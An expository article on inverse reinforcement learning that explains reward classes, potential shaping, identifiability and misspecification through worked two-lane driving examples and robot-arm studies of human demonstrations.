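# Reward-class richness and reward identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

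## What is a reward class in inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, and looks for behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem is to find a reward function under which a demonstrator's recorded behaviour scores well. This is useful because many tasks are easier to perform than to score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a competent driver weighs following distance, speed, lane and pedestrians but could not write down their relative weights.

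Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to control theory in 1964, when Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of the underlying cost function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formally stated the machine-learning version and gave three algorithms for it. They also identified its central difficulty, which is that any given behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. They called this degeneracy and handled it with a heuristic, choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

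In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward class is the set of reward functions the learning method can choose from. The designer fixes this set before looking at the data, and the method can never select a reward outside it, however many demonstrations it receives.

### The decision problem

The standard model of the demonstrator's situation is a Markov decision process. Each state $s$ contains everything about the present that matters for what happens next. For a driver, it might consist of her speed, her position in the lane and the distances to other cars. The actions $a$ are what she can do, such as brake or steer left. The transition probability $T(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, such as the chance that braking on a wet road slows the car in time. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, perhaps $-100$ for steering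 into another car. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a collision ten steps away counts about 35% as much as one now.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a driver's policy might give braking a probability of 0.95 when the gap ahead closes to one car length. A policy's value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from following it, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$.

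A demonstration is a recorded run of behaviour under the demonstrator's policy. For example, either Abbeel or Ng drove in their highway simulator for two minutes, which produced 1,200 observations at ten samples a second. The usual formulation treats the transition probabilities and the discount factor as known, so only the reward has to be inferred.

### From a few features to a full table

A feature is a number, computed from the state and action, that the designer thinks the demonstrator may care about. Speed is one, and so is the distance to the nearest car. The most common reward class consists of weighted sums of features,

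$$r(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k f_k(s,a),$$

where the designer supplies the features $f$ and the method finds the weights $w$. The feature span is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. Ng and Russell already used linear rewards of this sort for large state spaces. Abbeel and Ng built a whole theory of learning from demonstrations on them, and that made them the habitual starting point.

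Their simulator had 15 features. Five indicated the car's lane, counting the off-road strip on either side as a lane, and ten indicated the distance to the closest car in that lane. Speed was constant at 25 metres per second, so there was no speed feature. From a demonstration of considerate driving, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077, the right lane 0.032, and the other two road lanes 0.008 each. When the demonstrator instead hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234.

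Larger classes allow rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. For a driver with three numerical features (speed, lane position and distance to the next car), the linear class has three weights. Adding squares and products gives nine, which lets the reward penalize a short gap more at high speed, and adding cubic terms gives 19. These polynomial classes are nested, so each contains the one before it. Kernel methods let the reward vary more flexibly across feature space while keeping it similar where the features are similar. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, presented one such method as an alternative to the usual linear rewards, using a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth functions). A large neural network is more flexible again, but a network of fixed size need not contain every polynomial,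 so these classes can be ordered by size only roughly.

The richest class is the table, which has a free value for every state-action pair. If the driver's world has 20 speeds, 5 lane positions, 10 distances and 5 actions, the table has 5,000 values. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that the table is itself a linear class. If each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, the span of these features contains every possible reward.

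A reward class can only distinguish between states that its input features distinguish, however many weights it has. If the features leave out nearby schools, then polynomials, kernels and networks that use those features all give the same reward to two stretches of road that differ only in whether they pass a school. A table over the full states can give them different rewards. A class can therefore be enlarged either by combining the existing features more freely or by describing the world in more detail.

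### The soft-optimal demonstrator

Inferring reward from behaviour requires a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy depends on her reward. Ng and Russell assumed an optimal demonstrator, who takes only actions of the highest value. People make mistakes, and a single mistake contradicts this model.

A common alternative pays the agent a bonus for unpredictability. She maximises the expected discounted sum of $r(s,a) + \lambda H(\pi(\cdot|s))$. Here $H$ is the entropy of her choice, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\lambda > 0$ sets how much the bonus counts. The solution is the soft-optimal policy,

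$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{b}\exp\left(Q(s,b)/\lambda\right)},$$

where $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)V(s')$ is the value of taking $a$ now and continuing in the same manner, and $V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\lambda)$ is the value of being in $s$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this policy is always unique. A strictly optimal policy need not be, since actions can tie.

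Suppose the driver can either brake or coast, and braking is worth one unit more. With $\lambda = 1$ she brakes 73% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ she brakes more than 99.99% of the time, and as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero she becomes strictly optimal. Her imperfection is useful to the observer. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b),$$

so the frequencies of two actions show how far apart their values are. A strictly optimal driver who always brakes shows only that braking is at least as good as coasting, whether by a hair or by a mile.

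Economists derived the same model by assuming an agent who receives a private random shock to the payoff of each option and then picks the best one, such as a worker choosing between job offers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with $\lambda = 1$ and a standard distribution for the shocks, this agent and the entropy-seeking one behave identically, so we cannot distinguish them from any record of states and actions.

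### Why a policy never fixes the reward completely

Even a perfect record of the policy leaves the reward open. The best-known reason is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out for a different purpose, namely speeding up reinforcement learning with extra rewards that do no harm. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ by

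$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The entropy bonus does not involve $\Phi$, so the soft-optimal policy does not change either.

A shaped reward can be misleading. For example, if the right lane has a potential of 10 and the left lane 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping adds 9 to the reward for moving from left to right and subtracts 1 for every further step in the right lane. A reader would conclude that the driver loves changing lanes and dislikes the lane she has just moved into. But the discounted penalties for staying there forever add up to $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, which cancels the gain, and the shaping has no effect on what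 she does.

How much freedom is there in total? Cao and colleagues answer this exactly for rewards of the form $r(s,a)$ and a soft-optimal demonstrator. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and pick any function $v$ on the states. Then the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)v(s')$$

has precisely that policy as its soft-optimal policy and $v$ as its value function, and no other reward does both. Counting confirms it. With $n$ states and $k$ actions a table holds $nk$ numbers, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent facts. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one per state. For the driver's table the policy pins down 4,000 of the 5,000 numbers, and 1,000 are at the analyst's discretion. Subtract two such rewards from each other and the remainder is potential shaping, averaged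 over the next state.

Strict optimality is worse in this respect. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that under strict optimality a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and that multiplying a reward by a positive number changes nothing, which they compare to counting in dollars or in cents. Both ambiguities shrink under the soft model with a known $\lambda$, because a constant reward implies uniformly random actions and doubling the reward makes the driver visibly more consistent. Adding a constant to all rewards is undetectable under both models.

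### Well-specified and misspecified classes

A reward class is well-specified if some reward in it produces the demonstrator's behaviour under the assumed behaviour model, and misspecified if none does. The class is misspecified if, for example, the driver slows down outside schools on an empty road but the features cover only her lane and the distance to other cars.

This is a condition on behaviour, and it comes apart from the question whether the class contains the true reward. A class may lack the true reward and still be well-specified, because it contains a shaped copy. It may also contain the true reward and be misspecified, because the demonstrator departs from the behaviour model. People discount the future differently from the standard formula, for instance, and are often averse to risk. (Skalse and Abate reserve the word "misspecification" for errors of this sort in the behaviour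 model. Here it describes the reward class.)

Setting $v = 0$ in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, which scores each of the driver's actions by how often she already takes it. This reward reproduces any policy with no zero probabilities, so the full table is well-specified for every such policy, even when the demonstrator is nothing like a soft-optimal agent. A perfect fit from a full table is therefore not evidence that the reward means anything.

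### Imitation and transfer

Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. In imitation, the learner should act as well as the demonstrator in the same environment. In transfer, the learner uses the reward to work out afresh what to do in a changed environment. Transfer requires the right reward, not just one that fits the observed behavior, and so does finding out what a person actually values.

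Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is harmless for imitation under all the standard behaviour models, as long as the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. Abbeel and Ng had already built their algorithm around the same idea. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals earns the same return as the demonstrator under every reward in the span. Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm therefore need not recover the true reward. In the considerate style of driving, the demonstrator's figure for the right lane was 0.598 and the learned policy's was 0.604. Their guarantee also covers a mildly inadequate class. If the true reward is a weighted sum plus a leftover, the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to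 the largest value of that leftover.

A reward recovered from demonstrations can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose the driver demonstrates on dry roads, the method returns $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, and an engineer uses that reward to plan for ice. Under this reward, every state has value zero whatever the transition probabilities, so the soft-optimal policy is the same on ice as on dry roads. The car starts braking at the same distance as before and slides into the one ahead. The driver's true reward penalises collisions heavily, so planning with it would have made the car brake earlier. The two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour on dry roads, so no amount of dry-road data can distinguish them.

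An engineer who used three weights would probably not have had this problem, because a small class seldom contains the shaped copies of its own members, while the table contains all of them. But three weights may also be too few to describe what the driver cares about, and the natural fix is to add more. Does adding weights to reduce misspecification also make the reward harder to identify, make overfitting more likely, and increase the number of demonstrations needed?

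## What happens to the inferred reward as features are added?

Adding features can change the inferred reward from wrong to correct, and adding one more can then make the correct reward impossible to identify. Both effects can be calculated exactly in a two-state environment.

Suppose a driver is on an empty two-lane road. State A is the left lane and state B is the right lane. In each state she can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. She has no preference between the lanes but dislikes switching, so her true reward is −1 for switching and 0 for staying. The discount factor is 0.9, the entropy bonus has weight $\lambda = 1$, and she is equally likely to start in either lane.

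The lanes are alike to her, so they have the same value, and staying is worth exactly 1 more than switching. The soft-optimal formula gives her a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$ of staying in either lane. Suppose the observer knows this policy perfectly, as if from endless demonstrations, so that any error in the inferred reward must come from the reward class.

### Class 1: a unique wrong answer

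The designer guesses that the driver cares about which lane she is in, and supplies one feature, "in B", which is 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left. The reward is $w$ for every step in B. This reward has no penalty for changing lanes, so the same future rewards are available from both lanes, and the value of B exceeds the value of A by $w$. After discounting, the log-odds of heading for B rather than A are $0.9w$ in both lanes. If $p$ is the corresponding probability, the model stays in B with probability $p$ and stays in A with probability $1-p$.

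In Class 1, the two staying probabilities add up to 1 for every weight, but the driver's add up to 1.462. No weight reproduces her behaviour, so the class is misspecified.

Which weight comes closest? A natural measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the probability of her choices under her own policy and their probability under the model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show for tasks of fixed length that minimising the usual entropy-regularised loss amounts to minimising this divergence over whole trajectories. The driver spends half her time in each lane, so the misfit per decision is

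$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left[p(1-p)\right] - 0.582,$$

where 0.582 is the entropy of her own choices. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$, which means $w = 0$. The misfit there is $0.693 - 0.582 = 0.111$ nats (units of natural logarithm). At $w = 1$ it is already 0.209, and by symmetry it is the same at $w = -1$.

The zero reward is therefore the best-in-class reward, the member of the class whose policy comes closest to the demonstrator's. It is unique, but it is wrong because it implies that she tosses a coin at every step, and a reader would conclude that she doesn't care about anything. The misfit is 0.111 nats per decision, so over 100 decisions her own policy typically makes the record about 66,000 times more probable than coin tossing does.

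### Class 2: the true weights

Now we add the feature "switches", which is 1 whenever she changes lanes. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights on "in B" and "switches", and let $D$ be the value of B minus the value of A. The log-odds of staying are $-w_2 - 0.9D$ in A and $-w_2 + 0.9D$ in B. Both must equal 1 to match the driver, so $D = 0$ and $w_2 = -1$. Since the lanes have equal value and the penalty for switching is the same from each, being in B adds no reward, so $w_1 = 0$.

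Enlarging the reward class has the result people hope for here. The misfit falls from 0.111 to zero, and only the true weights, (0, −1), fit.

### Class 3: a line of perfect fits

The designer doesn't know that Class 2 was enough. Perhaps she suspects that the driver likes cruising in the left lane, so she adds a third feature, "stays in A". The true weights, now (0, −1, 0), still fit perfectly, but so does the result of adding any multiple of (19, 9, 18) to them.

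To see why, translate the three numbers into changes of reward. Staying in A collects only the third feature, so its reward changes by 18. Switching from A changes by 9 and staying in B by 19. Switching from B collects both "in B" and "switches", so it changes by 28. Now compare potential shaping. Give A the potential 180 and B the potential 190, and subtract the shaping term, which changes each reward by $\Phi(s) - 0.9\,\Phi(s')$:

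- staying in A: $180 - 162 = 18$
- switching from A: $180 - 171 = 9$
- staying in B: $190 - 171 = 19$
- switching from B: $190 - 162 = 28$

All four agree, so the change is pure shaping. The direction (19, 9, 18) is therefore unidentifiable, because moving the weights along it changes the reward but not the predicted behaviour. The identified set, meaning all rewards in the class that remain possible given perfect knowledge of the policy, is the line $(19t,\ -1+9t,\ 18t)$, with the true reward at $t = 0$.

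The unusual numbers come from a restriction that Class 3 still imposes. The reward for switching from B must equal the reward for staying in B plus the reward for switching from A. Only shaping terms with potentials in the ratio 18 to 19 satisfy this. Class 2 also fixes the reward for staying in A at zero, which forces both potentials to zero, so it had no unidentifiable direction. The same kind of check works for any set of features.

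The designer cannot detect the problem from the fit, because the misfit is zero both in Class 2 and at every point on the line in Class 3.

### The same rewards on a changed road

If the learner only has to drive on this road, the ambiguity does no harm. Now suppose a lane-keeping system overrides every attempt to leave the left lane, so that both actions in A keep the car in A. The driver still finds trying to leave a nuisance, so her true reward still favours staying by 1 and she chooses "stay" in A with probability 0.731, as before.

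Take the equally good fit at $t = -0.2$, whose weights are (−3.8, −2.8, −3.6).

| Choice | True reward | Change for $t = 1$ | Reward at $t = -0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 18 | −3.6 |
| Switch from A | −1 | 9 | −2.8 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 19 | −3.8 |
| Switch from B | −1 | 28 | −6.6 |

On the original road, this reward makes switching from A better by 0.8 in the current step. But switching leads to B, whose value is lower by 2, or 1.8 after discounting. Staying is therefore better by 1.0 overall, the same margin as for the driver. When the override makes both actions end in A, the discounted loss from ending up in B disappears and only the 0.8 advantage of switching remains, so the predicted probability of "stay" drops to 0.310.

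The alternative reward also gives wrong predictions in the right lane, where nothing has changed. Under the true reward, the driver still stays in B with probability 0.731. Under the alternative, the predicted probability drops to 0.368, because being in the blocked left lane is much less bad now that the higher-reward action no longer leads out of it.

Other points on the line give different predictions. In the blocked lane, the log-odds of "stay" are $1 + 9t$, so a suitable $t$ produces any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The perfect fit at $t = -0.2$ matches the driver's behaviour in that lane less well than the coin from Class 1 does, with a misfit of 0.374 nats per decision against 0.111 for the coin.

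Many learning methods would not pick $t = -0.2$, because they break ties in favour of small weights. The smallest weights on the line are about (0.22, −0.89, 0.21), and they predict "stay" in the blocked lane with probability 0.751. This is close to right, but only because of the true weights chosen for this example. A driver with true weights (−3.8, −2.8, −3.6) would behave identically on the original road, so the rule would pick the same small weights and again predict 0.751, when the correct probability would be 0.310. The preference for small weights is an assumption about the driver, and the demonstrations contain no evidence for it. Demonstrations on the blocked road would determine $t$, because the driver's choices there depend on it.

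### False certainty

Class 1 returned a single reward, which is wrong, while Class 3 returned an infinite set that contains the true one. Preferring the class with the unique answer would therefore mean accepting a wrong reward. A unique estimate shows only that the rewards in the class predict different behaviour from one another, not that any of them predicts the right behaviour.

More data makes this worse. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with an uninformative prior over the weight in Class 1 and then observes 10,000 decisions, half in each lane. Its estimate of the weight ends up very near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.022. The driver's actual policy gives these decisions a log-likelihood about 1,100 nats higher than the learner's best estimate does, which is overwhelming evidence against the whole class. The learner's uncertainty doesn't reflect this evidence, because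 Bayes' rule compares each weight only with the other weights, and a shortfall they all share cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

Estimation theory does not solve this problem either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that their guarantees hold under misspecification, but those guarantees are for convergence to the best-in-class reward, so in Class 1 the estimate reliably converges to zero.

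Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, show the same effect in a simulated robot arm that helps a person steer it. The robot knew two possible goals, and the arm followed the best path to a third. This path was unlikely under both known goals, but less unlikely under one of them, so the robot's belief in that goal quickly rose to 1. A scheme that shared control according to this belief would have taken all control from the person and steered the arm toward the wrong goal.

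### Testing whether any reward in the class fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for a robot to assess whether any of its hypotheses is right, as well as which one is. It models a person as choosing a trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R_\theta)$, where $R_\theta$ is the trajectory's reward under feature weights $\theta$. Here $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$, so the person acts at random when $\beta = 0$.

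Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights $\theta$ and interpret it as the robot's confidence that a given $\theta$ explains the behaviour. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so they restrict $\theta$ to length 1 to make the values of $\beta$ comparable. If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$, the robot signals that no $\theta$ explains the behaviour well.

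Class 1 would fail the test because, with a single feature and a fixed-length $\theta$, $\theta$ can only be +1 or −1, and the best $\beta$ is zero for both. Class 2 would rightly pass. Class 3 would also pass, including the fit that fails on the blocked road, because the test only measures how well a reward explains the observed behaviour.

Bobu and colleagues tried the test on people by asking 12 volunteers to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward class had three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the volunteers tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the correct weights with high confidence. When they tried to keep it away from their bodies, a distance that no feature measured, the belief was spread almost evenly over the weights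 and concentrated on the lowest values of $\beta$.

The robot's inferences were less reliable in two further cases. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from one such path the robot concluded with high confidence that the volunteer cared about the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered that confidence, because other volunteers took paths that ignored the laptop. In the second case, the feature was the distance to the table, which was in the class. The optimal path for that feature drops the cup to the table at once and slides it along, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure which feature mattered. All 12 together pointed to the right feature.

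The test also works on corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A much larger actual push suggests that the person was trying to change something other than those features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) illustrates what happens without the test. A woman pushes the arm away from her body, which also changes its height above the table, and the robot learns to stay closer to the table.

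In recorded corrections from another 12 people, the estimated $\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). A live study with 12 participants compared a robot that always learned from corrections with one that learned less when its confidence was low. The second robot ended up significantly closer to the desired motion when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two did equally well when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second robot. The correction results in the 2018 and 2020 papers come from the same experiments, so they count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is decent but supports only a narrow claim, because the tasks involved few features and the researchers chose which one to leave out.

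The test cannot distinguish a missing feature from a mistaken behaviour model. A low $\beta$ may mean that the person cares about something outside the reward class, that she is clumsy, or that her errors don't follow the assumed pattern. In the two-lane world, an observer could separate these explanations by counting choices, because a driver who stays 73% of the time in each lane isn't choosing at random. A robot arm almost never passes through the same state twice, so an observer can't count its choices this way.

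Bobu and colleagues themselves stress a more serious limit, which is that the test weakens as the class grows. In a rich class, some reward will usually explain a given demonstration fairly well, so the robot mistakes misspecification for slight noise. They expect that only a large and varied set of demonstrations can expose the problem. Enlarging the class to cure misspecification therefore also makes it harder to detect. The full table is the extreme case, because it fits any policy with no zero probabilities and the test then has no misfit to detect.

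### From detecting a gap to filling it

In Zurek and colleagues' method, the robot has low confidence when none of the known intentions explains the person's steering. It then hands back control, asks for demonstrations, infers a new reward from them and adds it to its list, whereas a robot that only ignored the steering would not learn what the person wanted. With the unknown third goal, confidence in both known goals stayed low enough to leave the person in full control, even as the belief in one of them went to 1.

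Sometimes the recorded data are incomplete. For example, a driver may be reacting to something that no sensor captured, and then no reward over the recorded states can explain her behaviour. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each trajectory a hidden factor that represents the missing information, to estimate how much of it could be influencing the behaviour. If the amount is small, an analyst can trust the data more.

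*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single $\beta$ with one for each feature. If a person pays no attention to a feature while demonstrating, its $\beta$ is near zero, and every value of its weight explains the data equally well. The true weight may be zero, or the person may have been concentrating on something else, such as keeping the cup upright. The weight is unidentifiable here because of what the person attended to, whereas in Class 3 the cause was the set of features. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks the person about them by name.

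In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected feature. Unguided demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.018, and showing participants the robot's current behaviour first made it worse by 0.016. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the value of asking but not how accurately the method detects neglected features. The method also takes the list of candidate features as given, so it can't find a feature that is missing from the list.

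*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds missing features. When confidence falls below the threshold, the robot asks the person to move the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to a spot away from it. A neural network learns a function that decreases along these paths, and this function becomes a new feature. In three tasks with one hidden feature each, the resulting rewards were closer to the true reward than those of a neural network trained on full demonstrations, at every amount of data tried. Twelve users in a simulator also taught features far better than chance, though all had a technical background and the researchers told them what to teach. The algorithm gives the new feature an initial weight of zero, then updates the weights from the person's original correction.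 It does not check whether the enlarged feature set now contains an unidentifiable direction.

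## When does a larger reward class make the reward unidentifiable?

A designer can check a feature set for unidentifiable directions before collecting demonstrations. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, those directions depend only on the features and the environment, so the designer doesn't need to know the demonstrator's reward. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) use linear algebra to state which directions are unidentifiable.

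### The intersection rule

For the full table, let $K$ be the set of all reward changes that leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged. If a reward $r$ produces the driver's policy, then the rewards in the table that produce it are exactly those of the form $r + k$ with $k$ in $K$. $K$ is a linear space because sums and scalar multiples of these changes also leave the policy unchanged.

A feature set restricts the choice to its span, $F$. Shehab and colleagues show that this restriction simply removes the rewards outside $F$. If $r$ is any reward in the span that fits, the identified set is therefore

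$$(r + K) \cap F = r + (K \cap F).$$

The unidentifiable directions are the members of $K \cap F$, the reward changes that the features can express and that leave the policy unchanged. If no reward in the span fits, the identified set is empty, but moving a best-fitting reward in the class along one of these directions still gives another that fits equally well.

For an endless discounted task, $K$ consists of the shaping terms $v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)v(s')$, with one free number per state. The two-lane road has two states, so $K$ is a plane in the four-dimensional space of reward tables. The span of Class 3 has three dimensions and meets that plane in a line, along the direction (19, 9, 18) found earlier.

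Constant rewards always belong to $K$, and feature sets often contain them by accident. Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator has five lane features, exactly one of which equals 1 at any moment. Raising all five weights by the same amount adds a constant to the reward, so even this small feature set has an unidentifiable direction. This ambiguity is harmless because a constant favours no action over another. It would matter only if the driver could end the task early, because a constant bonus would then be a reason to keep going.

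Other directions are more harmful. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that the inferred rewards must all equal the true reward up to a constant for every one of them to give the right behaviour in all environments close to the original one, under any safety limits. The proof covers soft-optimal demonstrators and some related models. This result is why "identifiable up to a constant" is the usual standard of success.

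### What one more feature can do

In nested classes, the span grows from $F$ to a larger $F'$, but $K$ stays the same because the environment determines it. Since $K \cap F'$ contains $K \cap F$, adding features can never remove an unidentifiable direction. If the smaller class is well-specified, the identified set can only stay the same or grow.

When does it grow? The dimension formula for linear spaces answers this:

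$$\dim(K \cap F) = \dim F + \dim K - \dim(K + F),$$

where $K + F$ is the set of all sums of a member of $K$ and a member of $F$. Suppose the designer adds a feature $g$ that is not already a weighted sum of the others, so that $\dim F$ rises by one.

If $g$ already lies in $K + F$, the last term doesn't change and the class gains an unidentifiable direction. Since $g$ then equals some reward in the old span plus a change that doesn't affect the policy, every reward that uses $g$ has the same policy as some reward that doesn't, and the class gains no new behaviour.

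If $g$ lies outside $K + F$, both dimensions rise by one and the increases cancel. The unidentifiable directions stay the same, and the class can now produce policies that it couldn't before.

A single added feature can therefore extend the range of behaviour the class explains or add an unidentifiable direction, but not both. On the two-lane road, adding "switches" extended the range, so that Class 2 could produce any pair of staying probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Adding "stays in A" could not extend the range further, so it could only add ambiguity.

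This result suggests that the trade-off is milder than people often assume, at least when the observer knows the policy perfectly. A feature that reduces the misfit does not by itself make the reward less identifiable. The reward becomes less identifiable when the designer adds features as a precaution and they explain nothing new. In practice, designers add features in batches, and a batch can easily reduce the misfit and make the reward less identifiable at the same time.

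The split into two cases requires a linear class. For a neural network or any other set of rewards, Shehab and colleagues note that the identified set is still the overlap between $r + K$ and the class, so it can't shrink as the class grows. But the overlap may have a different shape for different true rewards, so a designer can't determine identifiability once for the whole class.

### Counting features

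With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the table has $nm$ dimensions, and $K + F$ can't have more. If the $d$ features are independent, the formula gives

$$\dim(K \cap F) \ge d + \dim K - nm.$$

If the number of features plus the dimension of $K$ exceeds the number of state-action pairs, some direction must be unidentifiable. In an endless task with $n$ states and $m$ actions, $K$ has $n$ dimensions, so the limit is $n(m-1)$ features. This is also the number of independent action probabilities in the policy. On the two-lane road the limit is two features, so Class 3, which has three, must have an unidentifiable direction. For the driver with 1,000 states and five actions, the limit is 4,000 features.

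Hand-designed feature sets, with perhaps 15 or 50 features, are far below this limit, so whether the reward is identifiable depends on the kind of features rather than their number.

Even the weight on a single feature can be unidentifiable. Suppose a designer gives the right lane a higher potential and uses the discounted gain in potential as her feature, to measure progress towards that lane. This feature is pure shaping, like the lane-changing bonus described earlier, so a driver with a weight of 1,000 on it behaves the same as a driver with a weight of zero.

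Designers do use progress features, but they usually leave out the discount factor. Let the feature be 1 for moving right, −1 for moving left and 0 for staying. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of $w$ on this feature alone, the log-odds of heading for the right lane are $0.1w$, so the weight is identifiable, but only barely. Nine tenths of the feature's apparent effect cancels because every move to the right gives up the chance to collect the same reward later.

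At the other extreme, a designer can give every state its own free reward and still identify the result up to a constant. Shaping terms usually give different rewards to different actions in the same state, which a state-only reward cannot do. A shaping term fits into this class only if the expected potential of the next state, $\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)v(s')$, is the same for every action in each state. On the two-lane road, staying and switching lead to different lanes, so the two lanes must have equal potentials, and shaping can only add a constant to the reward. The same holds wherever only constant potentials meet the condition. In these cases, a class with a thousand state features can leave the reward less ambiguous than a class with one progress feature.

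### Grid worlds with and without features

Shehab and colleagues tested the theory in a 5-by-5 grid where the agent can move up, down, left or right. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent moves at random to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays where it is. The task lasts 15 steps.

The fixed length matters a great deal. Shehab and colleagues assume that the reward stays the same throughout the task, while the policy may change as the end approaches. A reward change $k$ then belongs to $K$ only if it is a shaping term at every step $j$ simultaneously,

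$$k(s,a) = v_j(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v_{j+1}(s'),$$

with $v$ equal to zero after the last step. The potentials may differ from step to step, but $k$ may not. (The condition applies only to states that the agent can reach by step $j$.)

On the last step the agent has no future to consider, so its choices depend only on the differences between immediate rewards. One step earlier, they also depend on what those choices lead to on the last step. The two-lane driver would therefore reveal more about her reward if she knew that her trip was about to end. Along the line of perfect fits in Class 3, her log-odds of staying in the left lane on the last decision would be $1 + 9t$, so knowing those log-odds would identify the true reward, which is at $t = 0$. This works only if the observer knows when the task ends and that the driver plans for it. If the reward may also vary with time, every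 step has its own $k$ and the full ambiguity from shaping returns.

In the open grid, the full table of 100 rewards was identifiable up to a constant from any starting cell, which Shehab and colleagues call strongly identifiable. The rewards were no longer strongly identifiable when the agent couldn't stay in place. Shehab and colleagues don't explain why, but colouring the grid like a chessboard shows the reason. If every step leads to a neighbouring cell, the agent always alternates between black and white cells. Adding 1 to the reward on black cells and subtracting 1 on white cells then changes the total reward by an amount that depends only on the starting cell.

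Shehab and colleagues also tried two grids with blocked cells. In one, the agent started inside a strip that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, it started at the bottom of the left column, where a wall made every action move it up. Neither grid was strongly identifiable, and the extra unidentifiable directions ran along the blocked cells. The reason is clearest in the second grid, where the agent has to climb the column before it can go anywhere else, so the rewards on the way up don't affect its choice of action.

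They then replaced the free rewards in the walled grid with two features, the negative Manhattan distances to a burger joint and to a charging station. Manhattan distance counts the horizontal and vertical steps between two cells. The reward was then strongly identifiable in all four landmark placements they present. These two features cannot produce a reward change confined to part of one column, which a table of free rewards can easily represent.

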